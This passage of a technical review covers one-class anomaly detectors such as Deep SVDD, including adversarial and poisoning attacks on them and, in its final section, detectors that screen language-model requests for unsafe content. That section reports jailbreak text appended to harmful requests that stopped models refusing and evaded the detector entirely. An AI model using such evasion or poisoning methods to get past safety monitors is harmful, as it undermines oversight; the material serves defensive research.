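A threshold fixed after training cannot adjust to changes in clutter, which can raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose the score is the power of a single echo, and clutter with average power μ exceeds a threshold t with probability exp(−t/μ). A false-alarm rate of 1% then requires t = 4.6μ. If the wind rises and doubles the average power, the same threshold gives a false-alarm rate of exp(−2.3), or 10%. Classical adaptive detectors estimate the clutter from target-free reference echoes, so they can follow such a change if those echoes are recent.

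### Emergency braking and self-driving in simulation

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) was an early paper to combine Deep SVDD with conformal detection. In its simulated car, a neural network estimated the distance to an obstacle from camera images, and a controller used the estimate to brake. The network was trained only on light rain, with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. In one test with heavier rain, which changed only the images and not the tyres' grip, the network's error grew to almost 11 metres and the car hit the obstacle.

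They trained Deep SVDD with the mean-distance objective on 8,160 images and used another 2,040 for calibration. An alarm for every image with a low p-value would have been too sensitive, so they combined the p-values from a sliding window of N images:

M = ∫₀¹ Π (ε pᵢ^(ε−1)) dε, where the product covers the N images in the window

M becomes large only when the window contains many small p-values. For ten p-values of 0.5, M is about 0.2. Changing one of them to 0.01 raises M only to about 0.4, but if all ten are 0.01, M is about 180 million. A single odd image, such as one with an unfamiliar road sign, therefore has little effect. But the p-value in this method omits the added 1, so an image that scores above all the calibration images has a p-value of zero, which makes M infinite in the formula as printed.

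The system raised an alarm when the logarithm of M passed a second threshold. In 108 braking episodes with light rain, it raised between zero and two false alarms, depending on the window length and threshold. It detected all 92 episodes with heavier rain, with an average delay of 12 to 21 images, or about 0.6 to 1 second. Scoring an image took about 2 milliseconds, well within the 50 milliseconds between images.

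The conformal guarantee does not cover these false-alarm counts. Successive camera images resemble one another, so they are not independent. Cai and Koutsoukos had to assume that the images within a short window are exchangeable. They also chose the alarm threshold by searching for one that kept the average delay below 25 images, and that search requires examples of heavy rain. The sample is small enough that, even with no false alarms in 108 episodes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7% per episode.

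In a second test, attackers painted black lines on the road to mislead a self-driving controller. The detector had 506 training images and 127 calibration images, and it raised an alarm in all 105 attacked episodes, 69 of which ended in a crash. But the paper does not report the number of false alarms on unpainted roads for this controller, and a detector that always raised an alarm would also have caught all 105 attacks.

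*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) also covers this kind of system. It cites the 2020 work and adaptive conformal inference, a 2021 method for data whose distribution changes. The method adjusts its error setting after each outcome. Applied to alarms, it would raise the threshold slightly after each false alarm and lower it slightly after each normal input that passed. This works only if someone finds out which inputs were normal.

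### Intrusion detection on a computer network

*One-Class Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Graphs* treats a computer network as a graph that changes over time, with machines as nodes and data flows between them as events. A neural network keeps a memory of each machine's past activity and produces one vector for the sender and one for the receiver. Deep SVDD then scores the two vectors joined together, using a centre that is trained along with the neural network.

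The researchers used a public data set that simulates five working days of office traffic, with attacks on every day except Monday. They trained on the first 200,000 events, all normal, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores. If new traffic resembled the training traffic, about 1% of normal events would trigger an alarm.

| Day | Normal events flagged | Attack events caught | Share of alarms that were attacks | AUROC |
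|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1,920 of 295,133 (0.7%) | 6,954 of 6,954 | 78% | 0.999 |
| Wednesday | 1,764 of 303,552 (0.6%) | 23,650 of 23,650 | 93% | 0.999 |
| Thursday | 55,184 of 342,292 (16.1%) | 2,038 of 2,044 | 4% | 0.994 |
| Friday | 1,471 of 278,168 (0.5%) | 204,053 of 205,300 | 99% | 0.995 |

On three days the false-alarm rate was below the intended 1%, even though the threshold was set on training data. The share of alarms that were correct still differed widely between those days, because the base rate of attacks was 42% in Friday's test events but only 2% in Tuesday's.

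On Thursday the threshold failed, although the AUROC hardly changed. An AUROC of 0.994 means that, on average, only 0.6% of normal events scored higher than an attack. A threshold that flagged 3% of Thursday's normal events would therefore have caught at least about 80% of the attacks, with some 10,000 false alarms instead of 55,000. (If more than about a fifth of the attacks had scored below that threshold, the average would have been above 0.6%.)

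The paper does not explain Thursday's result. Normal traffic may have changed since Monday, although the researchers had assumed that traffic is distributed similarly from day to day. The training run may also have been poor, or some traffic may have been mislabelled. The labels depend on the attacker's address, the victim's address and the time of the attack, so any related traffic outside these limits would count as normal.

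The high AUROCs should also be read with some caution, since most attacks came from a single machine that never appeared in the training data. To test whether the detector was only reacting to an unknown machine, the researchers added 500 normal events under that machine's identity to the training data for Friday. The AUROC stayed high, at 0.999.

### When conditions drift

Normal conditions shift as seasons pass, parts wear and users change their habits. The calibration data and the new data are then no longer exchangeable, so the false-alarm rate can rise to any level, or fall while the detector misses more anomalies.

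An operator can look for drift in the p-values. If conditions have not changed, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a long run of small values suggests that something has changed. It does not show whether the machine is failing or its normal behaviour has shifted. Bates and colleagues prove that Fisher's method, a common way to combine many p-values into one test, raises false alarms too often when the p-values share a calibration set, and they provide a correction. Without it, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5% when the calibration set is large and there are three times as many new inputs.

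The usual remedy is to recalibrate on recent normal data, but someone has to confirm that these data are normal. If a bearing is slowly failing and its score rises a little each month, recalibrating every month will raise the threshold too, and the fault may never trigger an alarm. Comparing new readings with the original calibration set as well would expose the gradual rise.

Recalibration changes the threshold but not how inputs rank by score. It might have been enough for Thursday's network traffic, where the attacks still scored higher than nearly all normal events. It would not help with a pump whose healthy readings at a new speed score higher than faults at the old one. In that case, the engineer has to retrain the detector or change its features.

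## Adversarial inputs and poisoned training data

In the tests described so far, nobody was trying to evade the detector. Even the attackers who painted black lines on a simulated road were trying to mislead the car's controller. An attacker might alter an input to fool another classifier, alter it to lower its score on the SVDD detector itself, or slip examples into the training data to move the boundary. Because these attacks work differently, a detector that handles one well may fail against another.

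### Images altered to fool another classifier

In 2018, Ruff and colleagues tested whether Deep SVDD could recognise altered photographs of stop signs. They trained it on 780 photographs of German stop signs, then tested it on 270 normal ones and 20 altered with Boundary Attack, which looks for small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

| Method | AUROC | Standard deviation over ten runs |
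|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, mean-distance | 0.803 | 0.028 |
| Autoencoder | 0.791 | 0.030 |
| Deep SVDD, soft-boundary | 0.778 | 0.049 |
| Isolation forest | 0.738 | 0.009 |
| Kernel SVDD | 0.675 | 0.012 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.605 | 0.017 |

The differences between the top three methods are smaller than their standard deviations. The test set also has only 20 altered images, so moving one of them from the lowest score to the highest would raise the AUROC by 0.05, twice the gap between the first and third methods. The lead over kernel SVDD is more convincing, though 20 images of one kind of sign are still weak evidence.

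The signs with the highest scores included badly cropped ones and ones photographed from odd angles. These count as false alarms in the test, although an operator might want to see them. Their high scores suggest that Deep SVDD was responding to anything unusual in the picture and had not learned to recognise tampering. The test also doesn't measure how well Deep SVDD would detect attacks by someone who knows about the detector, because nobody had altered the images to lower their Deep SVDD scores.

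### Why a small change can move the score a long way

Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of 1,000 vibration features, half with weight +1 and half with weight −1. Raising each feature in the first half by 0.01 and lowering each of the rest by 0.01 increases the output by 10, although the Euclidean length of the change is only 0.32. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and move the output by about 0.3. A detector can therefore tolerate ordinary sensor noise and still fail against an attacker who chooses the direction of each change.

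The Lipschitz constant L of a network limits this effect. It is the smallest number for which

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y

In the example, L is √1000, or about 32. Changing an input by a length δ can move its distance r from the centre by at most Lδ, so the squared distance stays at or below (r + Lδ)² and, if Lδ is less than r, at or above (r − Lδ)². To bring an anomaly inside a sphere of radius R, an attacker needs a change of length at least (r − R)/L. With r = 8 and R = 2, this minimum is 6 if L is 1, but only 0.19 if L is 32.

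A low L does not by itself make a detector robust. Dividing all of a network's outputs by ten divides L, r and R by ten, so the attacker's task is no harder. A collapsed network has L = 0, so perturbing an input never changes its output, but it also cannot distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from normal ones.

Kernel SVDD with a Gaussian kernel has such a bound. The squared distance between two mapped points, 2 − 2K(x, y), is at most 2‖x − y‖²/s², so L is at most √2/s, and a narrower kernel gives a weaker guarantee. For a deep network, multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance gives an upper bound on L, but this bound is often far too loose to be useful. For example, ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024.

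### Attacks on the detector's own score

Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, attacked Deep SVDD's score directly on ten image data sets. The attack could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255 in small images and 2 in larger ones, and it lowered Deep SVDD's average AUROC from 0.673 to 0.041.

An AUROC so far below 0.5 is possible because the attack both lowered the scores of anomalies and raised those of normal images. Few real attackers can do both, since an intruder trying to hide an anomaly usually cannot alter other people's normal traffic. An attacker who wants operators to switch the detector off, however, might try to cause many false alarms. The figure of 0.041 is therefore a worst case, and it also assumes that the attacker has full access to the network.

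Measured robustness depends heavily on how the attack is run. *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.317 for Deep SVDD on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.087 in the other paper, even though both set the same limits on changes to the inputs. It used 100 attack steps from one starting point, while the other paper used 1,000 steps from each of ten, which probably explains part of the gap. But six other detectors have identical CIFAR-10 figures in both papers, so these settings may not be the only difference.

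### Certified limits

Attacks of this kind can show that a detector is weak, but if they fail, a better attack might still succeed. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, instead built a detector from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so L is at most 1. Its score estimates how far an input lies inside or outside the region that the target class fills. The network trains on normal examples and on artificial points that the method moves towards the current boundary. An ordinary network trained against such points on simple two-dimensional data had slopes of at least 27 on every data set and at least 1,421 on one of them.

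With L at most 1, the researchers can compute a certified AUROC, a lower bound on the detector's AUROC under any attack within a given limit. If an attacker can change each score by up to δ, an anomaly is certain to outrank a normal input only if its original score is more than 2δ higher. Detector A from the opening example gives anomalies scores of 9, 8 and 1 and normal inputs scores of 6, 4 and 3, for an AUROC of 6/9. With δ = 1.2, the anomaly scores more than 2.4 higher in only five of the nine pairs, so the certified AUROC is 5/9.

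On handwritten digits, the detector's AUROC was 0.955 without an attack. Its certified AUROC, the proven lower bound under attack, was 0.899 for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.06 and 0.575 for changes of up to 0.28. On CIFAR-10, the three figures were 0.574, 0.488 and 0.225. The proof does not rule out an attack that lowers the AUROC to 0.225, but such an attack may not exist.

The certificates also cover smaller changes than those used in the attacks on Deep SVDD described above. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of 0.87, about three times the largest certified change. When Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues attacked this kind of detector under their own limits, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.587 to 0.313. The lower score is still much better than Deep SVDD's under the same attack, but it is below the 0.5 expected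 from guessing.

The main drawback is weaker detection of ordinary anomalies. When trained on cats and tested with dogs as anomalies, Béthune and colleagues' detector barely exceeded an AUROC of 0.55. They attribute this to its reliance on distances between pixels.

In *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a different method for tabular data. They train a network to output −z for every normal input z and use the length of the sum of z and the output as the anomaly score. A network with constant output has a high loss on this task, unlike in Deep SVDD. They prove that the score has a finite Lipschitz constant, and their method had the highest average AUROC of 45 methods over 47 data sets. That ranking is for detection without attacks, and the proof guarantees useful robustness only if the constant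 is small, since every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, including those that attackers fool easily.

### Training for altered inputs

Adversarial training is the most common defence without a certificate. At each step, it finds small changes to the training images that raise the loss, then updates the network to reduce the loss on the changed images. One-class training has no anomalies to change, so Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues make artificial ones. Their method, COBRA, applies at least two strong distortions to a normal image, such as rotating it or cutting it up and rearranging the pieces. It keeps the result only if its p-value under a density model of the normal images is below 0.05. Training then pulls lightly edited copies of an image together and pushes each image away from its distorted version.

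ZARND, the method in *Killing it with Zero-Shot*, needs no new training. It takes features from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet and scores each input by its distance to the nearest normal examples. On CIFAR-10, this score had an AUROC of 0.897 without an attack and 0.624 under attack. With an ordinary ImageNet network, the AUROC was 0.939 without an attack and 0.000 under attack, so good features can make a detector more accurate without making it harder to fool.

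The next table gives the results that Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues obtained with their stronger attack.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | Ten data sets, no attack | Ten data sets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.648 | 0.087 | 0.673 | 0.041 |
| Mean-Shifted Contrastive learning | 0.972 | 0.048 | 0.862 | 0.037 |
| Signed distance (Béthune and colleagues) | 0.587 | 0.313 | 0.645 | 0.297 |
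| ZARND | 0.897 | 0.560 | 0.804 | 0.397 |
| COBRA | 0.837 | 0.623 | 0.841 | 0.658 |

Robustness has a price here too. Without adversarial training, COBRA's average AUROC on unaltered images rose from 0.841 to 0.907.

Some of COBRA's results also look too good. On handwritten digits, its AUROC was 0.928 without an attack and 0.964 under attack. A fully effective attack could not raise the AUROC, because the attacker could always leave the images unchanged. Unless the published figure is a mistake, the attack missed the most harmful changes, and COBRA may also be less robust on other data sets than reported. The CIFAR-10 result is more credible because several attacks with full access to the network gave similar figures. The strongest reduced the AUROC to 0.607.

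*RODEO* (2025), another robust detector, reports an AUROC of 0.874 on CIFAR-10 without an attack and about 0.70 under each of two strong attacks. An attack without access to the network's internals reduced the AUROC only to 0.856, and COBRA's performance fell by a similarly small amount under such an attack. Keeping the network private may therefore help, although an attacker could train a similar network and develop attacks on it.

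Detectors that learn from a handful of images have the same weakness. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that an attack cut their AUROC on industrial images from above 0.75 to between about 0.21 and 0.34. With the paper's defence and four normal example images, AUROC under attack was 0.762, 0.618 and 0.594 on three datasets. The defence lowered AUROC on unaltered images by at most 0.031. However, a detector with an AUROC of about 0.6 still offers little protection against an attacker.

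### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Retraining a detector on new data lets it follow changes in normal behaviour, but also gives outsiders some influence over the boundary. Since the centre is a weighted mean of the training points, any new point with non-zero weight pulls the centre towards it. Accidental contamination has the same effect, but an attacker can choose where to place points and keep adding them. The risk remains even if the detector accepts only new points that fall inside the current sphere, because many points near one side can gradually shift the sphere in that direction.

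Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far poisoned training data can move a detector's centre. Their detector has a fixed radius and uses the ordinary mean as its centre, as SVDD does when ν = 1. They assume that the attacker knows the detector and its training data but can only add new points. Assuming this much knowledge is a sensible precaution, because anyone who can watch a server's traffic can collect much the same normal requests as the detector.

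If the detector starts with n points and never discards any, i poisoned points can move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If it keeps only n points and replaces an old one each time, the limit is i/n radii. For n = 1,000, an attacker who supplies all the new data needs approximately:

| Movement of the centre | Poisoned points, all data kept | Poisoned points, only 1,000 kept |
|---|---|---|
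| 0.5 radii | 650 | 500 |
| 1 radius | 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,100 | 3,000 |

A detector that keeps all its points is harder to poison because each new point has less influence, but this also makes it adapt increasingly slowly to genuine changes. If the detector instead discards a point for each new one, it makes little difference whether that point is the oldest or a random one. Discarding the point nearest to the new one preserves variety, but in simulations the centre still moved at a steady rate, and faster when there were more features.

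The outlook is much better if the attacker supplies only a share ε of the new data. Suppose the centre has moved D radii from the mean of the normal data. Each poisoned point can lie at most one radius further out, so on average the poisoned points pull the centre outwards with strength ε. The normal points pull it back with strength (1 − ε)D. The two balance when

D = ε/(1 − ε)

With 5% of the data, the attacker can therefore move the centre by only about 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts.

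This calculation assumes that the detector keeps learning from every normal point, even those outside the moving sphere. Kloft and Laskov also analysed a detector that rejects such points but returns to a safe earlier state if its false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. The average movement is then at most (ε + α(1 − ε))/((1 − ε)(1 − α)). For ε = 0.05 and α = 0.005, this is 0.058 radii, so a strict limit on false alarms preserves most of the protection.

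The researchers tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. When the attacker controlled all the new data, replacing at most 35% of the training points was enough to make the detector accept an attack. When the attacker controlled only part of the new data, the calculated share needed ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, depending on the type of attack. In a simulation of the type that needed 15.2%, the attack failed with 14% of the data and succeeded with 16%. These shares are low because the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere. The researchers had made them resemble normal requests in everything except the harmful part.

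### Defences for retraining

The bounds are a reason to limit how much of the training data can come from any one source. Supplying 15% of all requests to a busy website could be expensive for an attacker, but on a quiet internal server one compromised machine might easily send that much. An operator can cap each machine's contribution, although an attacker who controls many machines can get around the cap.

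Kloft and Laskov also recommend holding new data for a period, such as 24 hours, before training on them. The operator can use this time to estimate the false-alarm rate and stop the updates if it is too high. In their tests, a limit of 0.5% worked for a detector designed for a rate of 0.1%. The estimate requires normal data that the attacker has not influenced, such as an archived calibration set. Comparing the current centre with an archived one would also reveal slow movement that never pushes the false-alarm rate over the limit.

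However, both bounds assume that the normal data keep the same mean, whereas users usually retrain because normal behaviour has changed. The bounds also do not apply to SVDD with a small ν, where the attacker's points can have far more weight than their share of the data. With ν = 0.05, 5% of the points could determine the centre entirely. A user who has to retrain on unchecked data may be safer using the plain mean as the centre.

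Deep SVDD normally keeps its centre fixed, so poisoned data change the network's weights instead. Retraining on these data makes the network map similar inputs close to the centre. A Lipschitz bound does not protect against this, because the attacker changes the network, not the input.

Poisoning is also a concern in federated learning, where several organisations train one detector together without sharing their raw data. The method in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* removes compromised participants from the joint training of a soft-boundary Deep SVDD detector. Like a cap on each machine's contribution, this acts on the source of the data, so nobody has to judge each example. It depends on recognising which participants are compromised, and an honest organisation with unusual traffic could look much like one that an attacker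 controls.

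## Detecting unsafe requests to language models

Companies that run language models often screen requests with classifiers trained on labelled examples of harm. Attackers keep finding new methods, so the training data may not include the kinds of requests that are most important to catch. A detector trained only on safe requests avoids this problem in principle, because its developers don't have to predict new attacks.

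The argument that this will work has three premises:

1. Safe traffic fills a region that a detector can learn from examples.
2. Unsafe traffic falls outside that region.
3. New harmless traffic falls inside it.

The last two premises do not hold for the cooking assistant described earlier. Its detector would tend to pass the question about sleeping tablets and flag the one about a Portuguese tax return.

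Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that adversarial prompts must depart from the patterns of natural language to exploit a model. This is plausible for attacks that append strings of odd characters to a request, but the claim needs testing because people can also ask for harmful things in ordinary English.

### The September 2026 study

The most direct test of SVDD's relatives on this problem is the September 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which used six language models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes an activation, a list of numbers that carries information about the text so far. In these models, each list had 1,536 to 4,096 numbers.

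The researchers recorded one activation per example, at the last token of the model's own response, so the activation reflects how the model handled the request as well as the request itself. The detector can score an example only after the model finishes its response, although an operator could still withhold that response from the user. The safe examples include the model's correct refusals of attacks, so a harmful request counts as safe if the model refused it.

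Each model had about 206,000 safe examples, 80% of them for training. The safe examples covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday instructions. The roughly 314,000 unsafe examples came from three collections: BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (toxic and hateful language) and HarmBench (attacks generated by eight algorithms). The main results are averages over these three collections.

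The safe set also included the harmless parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen. This makes the test more convincing, because a detector cannot do well just by recognising which collection an example came from. But even "safe-only" training relied on safety labels, which were needed to pick out the harmless parts. The researchers also chose each detector's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples.

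### Results for SVDD and its relatives

The table gives the lowest and highest results across the six models. FreqMask-KM and LearnedMask-LoRA are the researchers' own detectors. The supervised probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 0.972 to 0.993 | 0.876 to 0.964 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.794 to 0.919 | 0.359 to 0.719 |
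| FreqMask-KM | 0.762 to 0.937 | 0.264 to 0.675 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.780 to 0.942 | 0.343 to 0.725 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.756 to 0.914 | 0.264 to 0.641 |
| One-class SVM | 0.756 to 0.886 | 0.185 to 0.694 |
| CVDD | 0.545 to 0.712 | 0.132 to 0.428 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.389 to 0.665 | 0.022 to 0.116 |

The one-class SVM used a Gaussian kernel on all six models, which makes it equivalent to kernel SVDD. Its row therefore also shows how kernel SVDD would have ranked the same activations with the same settings. Its results are moderate, but far better than those of Deep SVDD.

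Deep SVDD had an average AUROC below 0.5 on three of the models. On Ministral 8B the average was 0.389, so unsafe examples were usually closer to the centre of the sphere than safe ones. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.611, but a user would need labelled unsafe examples to know to do this. On Gemma 4 26B, reversing the scores would lower the AUROC from 0.665 to 0.335.

These averages are also unstable. The standard deviation over five training runs on Ministral was 0.152, so some runs may well have been above 0.5. Deep SVDD was clearly of little use, but the evidence that it was worse than guessing is weaker. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught between 2.2% and 11.6% of unsafe examples, compared with 5% for guessing.

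It is unclear which Deep SVDD objective the researchers used. They describe training with the mean-distance objective, but they also tuned ν, which only the soft-boundary objective uses. The results therefore do not show which objective failed or whether slack would have helped.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to compressing all the safe data into a single representation. This is consistent with the difficulty of using a single centre for target classes made of several groups. Hypersphere collapse may also have contributed, though total collapse would give an AUROC of 0.5, not less. The researchers do not report checking for collapse or say whether their network had bias terms.

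CVDD, which learns a separate centre for each theme in the data, outperformed Deep SVDD but did worse than the one-class SVM on every model. Both CVDD and Deep SVDD train a network to produce new features, whereas the Gaussian mixture and the Mahalanobis distance use the activations almost unchanged. As with photographs, a simple score on good existing features beat a network trained for the task.

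### Clusters and masks

Chen and colleagues offer a theory of why safe-only detection can work on activations with thousands of dimensions. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a sum of a few directions, each standing for a concept. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these concepts. It is a network that rewrites an activation h as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Training minimises the average of:

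‖h − D(z)‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

D is the part of the network that rebuilds the activation. The features cannot be negative, so the second term penalises every active one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In this study z had 16,384 features, of which about 66 were active in an average example on LLaMA3 8B.

Under the theory, similar examples also share most of their active features, a property the researchers call local sparsity. Answers to cooking questions might use one small set of features and answers about computer code another. Each group then varies in only a few dimensions, so a detector can learn its shape from far fewer examples than 16,384 dimensions would normally require.

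FreqMask-KM uses this idea in four steps:

1. Convert every safe activation into sparse features.
2. Group the safe examples into 50, 100 or 200 clusters with k-means.
3. Keep only the features that are active most often across all the safe data, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model. This selection is the mask.
4. Score a new input by finding the nearest cluster centre and adding up the absolute differences between the input and that centre over the kept features.

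Suppose the mask keeps two features and the nearest centre has the values 3 and 2. An input with the values 3.5 and 1 scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and an input with the values 9 and 2 scores 6.

LearnedMask-LoRA instead learns a separate mask for each cluster. On four of the models, it also slightly adjusts the autoencoder for each cluster. Its score is the error in reconstructing the activation, so an input scores highly if the features that suit its cluster cannot describe it.

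### Does local sparsity explain the results?

The researchers tested their theory by changing one part of the method at a time. These are average AUROCs over the five larger models:

| Detector | Features | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | 0.893 |
| Gaussian mixture | Activations | 0.903 |
| CVDD | Trained network | 0.692 |
| CVDD | Sparse features | 0.806 |
| FreqMask-KM, one mask for all clusters | Sparse features | 0.904 |
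| FreqMask-KM, a mask for each cluster | Sparse features | 0.790 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | Sparse features | 0.909 |

Replacing CVDD's trained network with sparse features raised its AUROC by 0.114, which supports the use of a sparse autoencoder. Masking raised the AUROC of FreqMask-KM from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss 20B and from 0.766 to 0.856 on Gemma, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models.

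The evidence that a detector needs local structure is weak. A Gaussian mixture without sparse features or a mask did as well as FreqMask-KM, and Mahalanobis distance, which fits a single Gaussian to all the safe data, was only 0.016 behind the best method. FreqMask-KM got much worse when each cluster had its own mask, even though this version follows the theory more literally. Chen and colleagues argue that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, by design or implicitly. That would account for the Gaussian mixture's result, but counting implicit use also makes the theory hard to disprove.

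They did find that the safe data vary in few dimensions. On LLaMA3, 22 directions captured 90% of the variation within a typical cluster, measured over the features most often active in it. But the whole safe set needed only 72 directions to reach 90%, which is already few compared with 16,384. This may be why a single bell curve works so well.

They also prove that the number of examples FreqMask-KM requires to find the right mask grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, while the error in estimating each cluster's centre depends on how many of the kept features vary within that cluster. The proof leaves clustering errors as separate terms and does not show that they are small. It concerns only how accurately the detector learns the safe region, and the researchers state that local sparsity alone cannot show whether that region excludes unsafe inputs.

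Safe traffic therefore seems to fill a region that a detector can learn. Choosing the settings is harder. FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.914 on Ministral with 50 clusters, but 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3 8B, keeping 200 features gave 0.915 and keeping 50 gave 0.378. A user with no unsafe examples could not tell which of these settings was better.

### Unsafe requests inside the safe region

For each model, the best detector trained only on safe examples caught between 36% and 73% of unsafe examples at a threshold that flagged 5% of safe ones.

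Chen and colleagues also compared the features of safe and unsafe examples in the same cluster. The features usually active in each group had a median overlap of at least 94% on every model. Unsafe examples differed mostly in how strongly these features were active, like the input with the values 9 and 2 above. Every model also had clusters in which unsafe examples tended to be closer to the centre than safe ones, so unsafe traffic does not always lie beyond the edge of the safe data.

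In an attack on the guarded models, the attacker added text to 50 harmful requests and adjusted it to make the model stop refusing. This succeeded for 49 requests on LLaMA3 and 47 on the smallest model, Qwen 1.5B, and FreqMask-KM flagged none of them. The researchers treat this as a known weakness of fixed defences and claim only to detect attacks that do not adapt to the defence. But this attacker adjusted the text only to stop the model refusing, not to lower the anomaly score, and the resulting requests still fell inside the safe region.

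The main averages may also overstate how well FreqMask-KM performs. Its average TPR is 0.264 to 0.675 when the three categories count equally. When the researchers pooled all the unsafe examples for a later test, the TPR was 0 to 0.295 at the same false-alarm rate. The gap could arise if the categories differ greatly in size, because the largest would dominate the pooled figure.

*Trust The Typical* introduces T3, a detector that works on the text itself and trains on about 40,000 safe prompts. Three existing models each turn a prompt into a vector, and T3 computes four statistics about each vector's neighbours, such as whether the vector is as close to some safe prompt as that prompt's own neighbours are. A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel, or a Gaussian mixture, then learns the normal range of these twelve numbers. Two of the four statistics depend on the other prompts under test, so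 a prompt's score can change with its batch.

Ganguly and colleagues report good results with as few as 1,000 safe prompts, which is further evidence that the safe region is learnable. The share of harmful prompts that fall outside it varies greatly between collections. The table compares the AUROC of T3 with that of DuoGuard, a supervised safety filter.

| Harmful examples | T3, one-class SVM | T3, Gaussian mixture | DuoGuard |
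|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.827 |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 0.968 | 0.824 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.728 | 0.853 |
| XSTest (short, plain questions) | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.842 |

T3 did very well on offensive posts from social media, but its safe examples were instructions and questions for an assistant, so a detector could separate the two by style without recognising that the posts were offensive. On BeaverTails and XSTest, where harmful prompts read more like ordinary questions, T3 did much worse than the supervised filter. ViM, an older out-of-distribution method, had an AUROC of 0.157 on XSTest, which means it usually rated the harmful questions as more typical than the safe prompts. These results contradict the claim that harmful prompts have to be unusual.

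### New harmless requests

Chen and colleagues tested for false alarms with two harmless datasets that were absent from training. One was HellaSwag, where the task is to find the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. The other was HH-RLHF-helpful, which contains 43,835 examples of people asking an assistant for help. They added both to the safe side of the test and set the threshold to flag 5% of the familiar safe examples.

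| Model | New harmless examples flagged by FreqMask-KM | AUROC, FreqMask-KM | AUROC after calibration, FreqMask-KM | AUROC after calibration, LearnedMask-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.265 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 0.522 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 15.5% | 0.712 | 0.978 | 0.987 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.386 | 0.985 | 0.981 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 0.750 | 0.969 | 0.982 |
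| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 0.454 | 0.962 | 0.976 |

Before calibration, FreqMask-KM flagged most of the new harmless examples on four of the six models. On three models its AUROC was below 0.5. LearnedMask-LoRA was no better, with AUROCs between about 0.31 and 0.48. This is a serious failure because assistants are meant to handle requests for help, and it happened even though the training set was large and varied.

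### How calibration repairs the scores

The calibration in the last two columns of the table replaces each score s with:

g = a_c × s + b_c

The numbers a_c and b_c are fitted separately for each cluster c. Suppose an unsafe input in one cluster scores 10 and a harmless input in another scores 12. If the second cluster contains mostly new harmless material, calibration might subtract 5 from its scores, which would put the harmless input at 7, below the unsafe one. Applying the same increasing function to the scores in every cluster would not change their order.

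This works because unsafe and new harmless examples mostly fall in different clusters. On each model, two to nine clusters held half of the unsafe examples, and one to three other clusters held half of the new harmless ones. The scale of the raw scores also varies widely between clusters. On LLaMA3, the single threshold was above every safe score in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples, and below the median safe score in seven others.

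The researchers fitted the adjustments using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples (about 3,100), 1% of the new harmless ones (about 540) and half of the familiar safe ones. Even with roughly ten labelled examples of each kind, FreqMask-KM improved on every model, reaching AUROCs between 0.730 and 0.892. Clusters with few labels use an adjustment closer to the one fitted to all the labelled data, which keeps a handful of examples from distorting them.

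The calibrated detectors no longer rely only on safe examples, since they have also learned where unsafe examples cluster. The test drew its new harmless examples from the same two collections as the calibration labels, so it shows only that a few labels can correct a detector for a harmless domain the operator already knows about. Someone still has to notice the next unfamiliar domain and label examples from it.

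### False alarms in other studies

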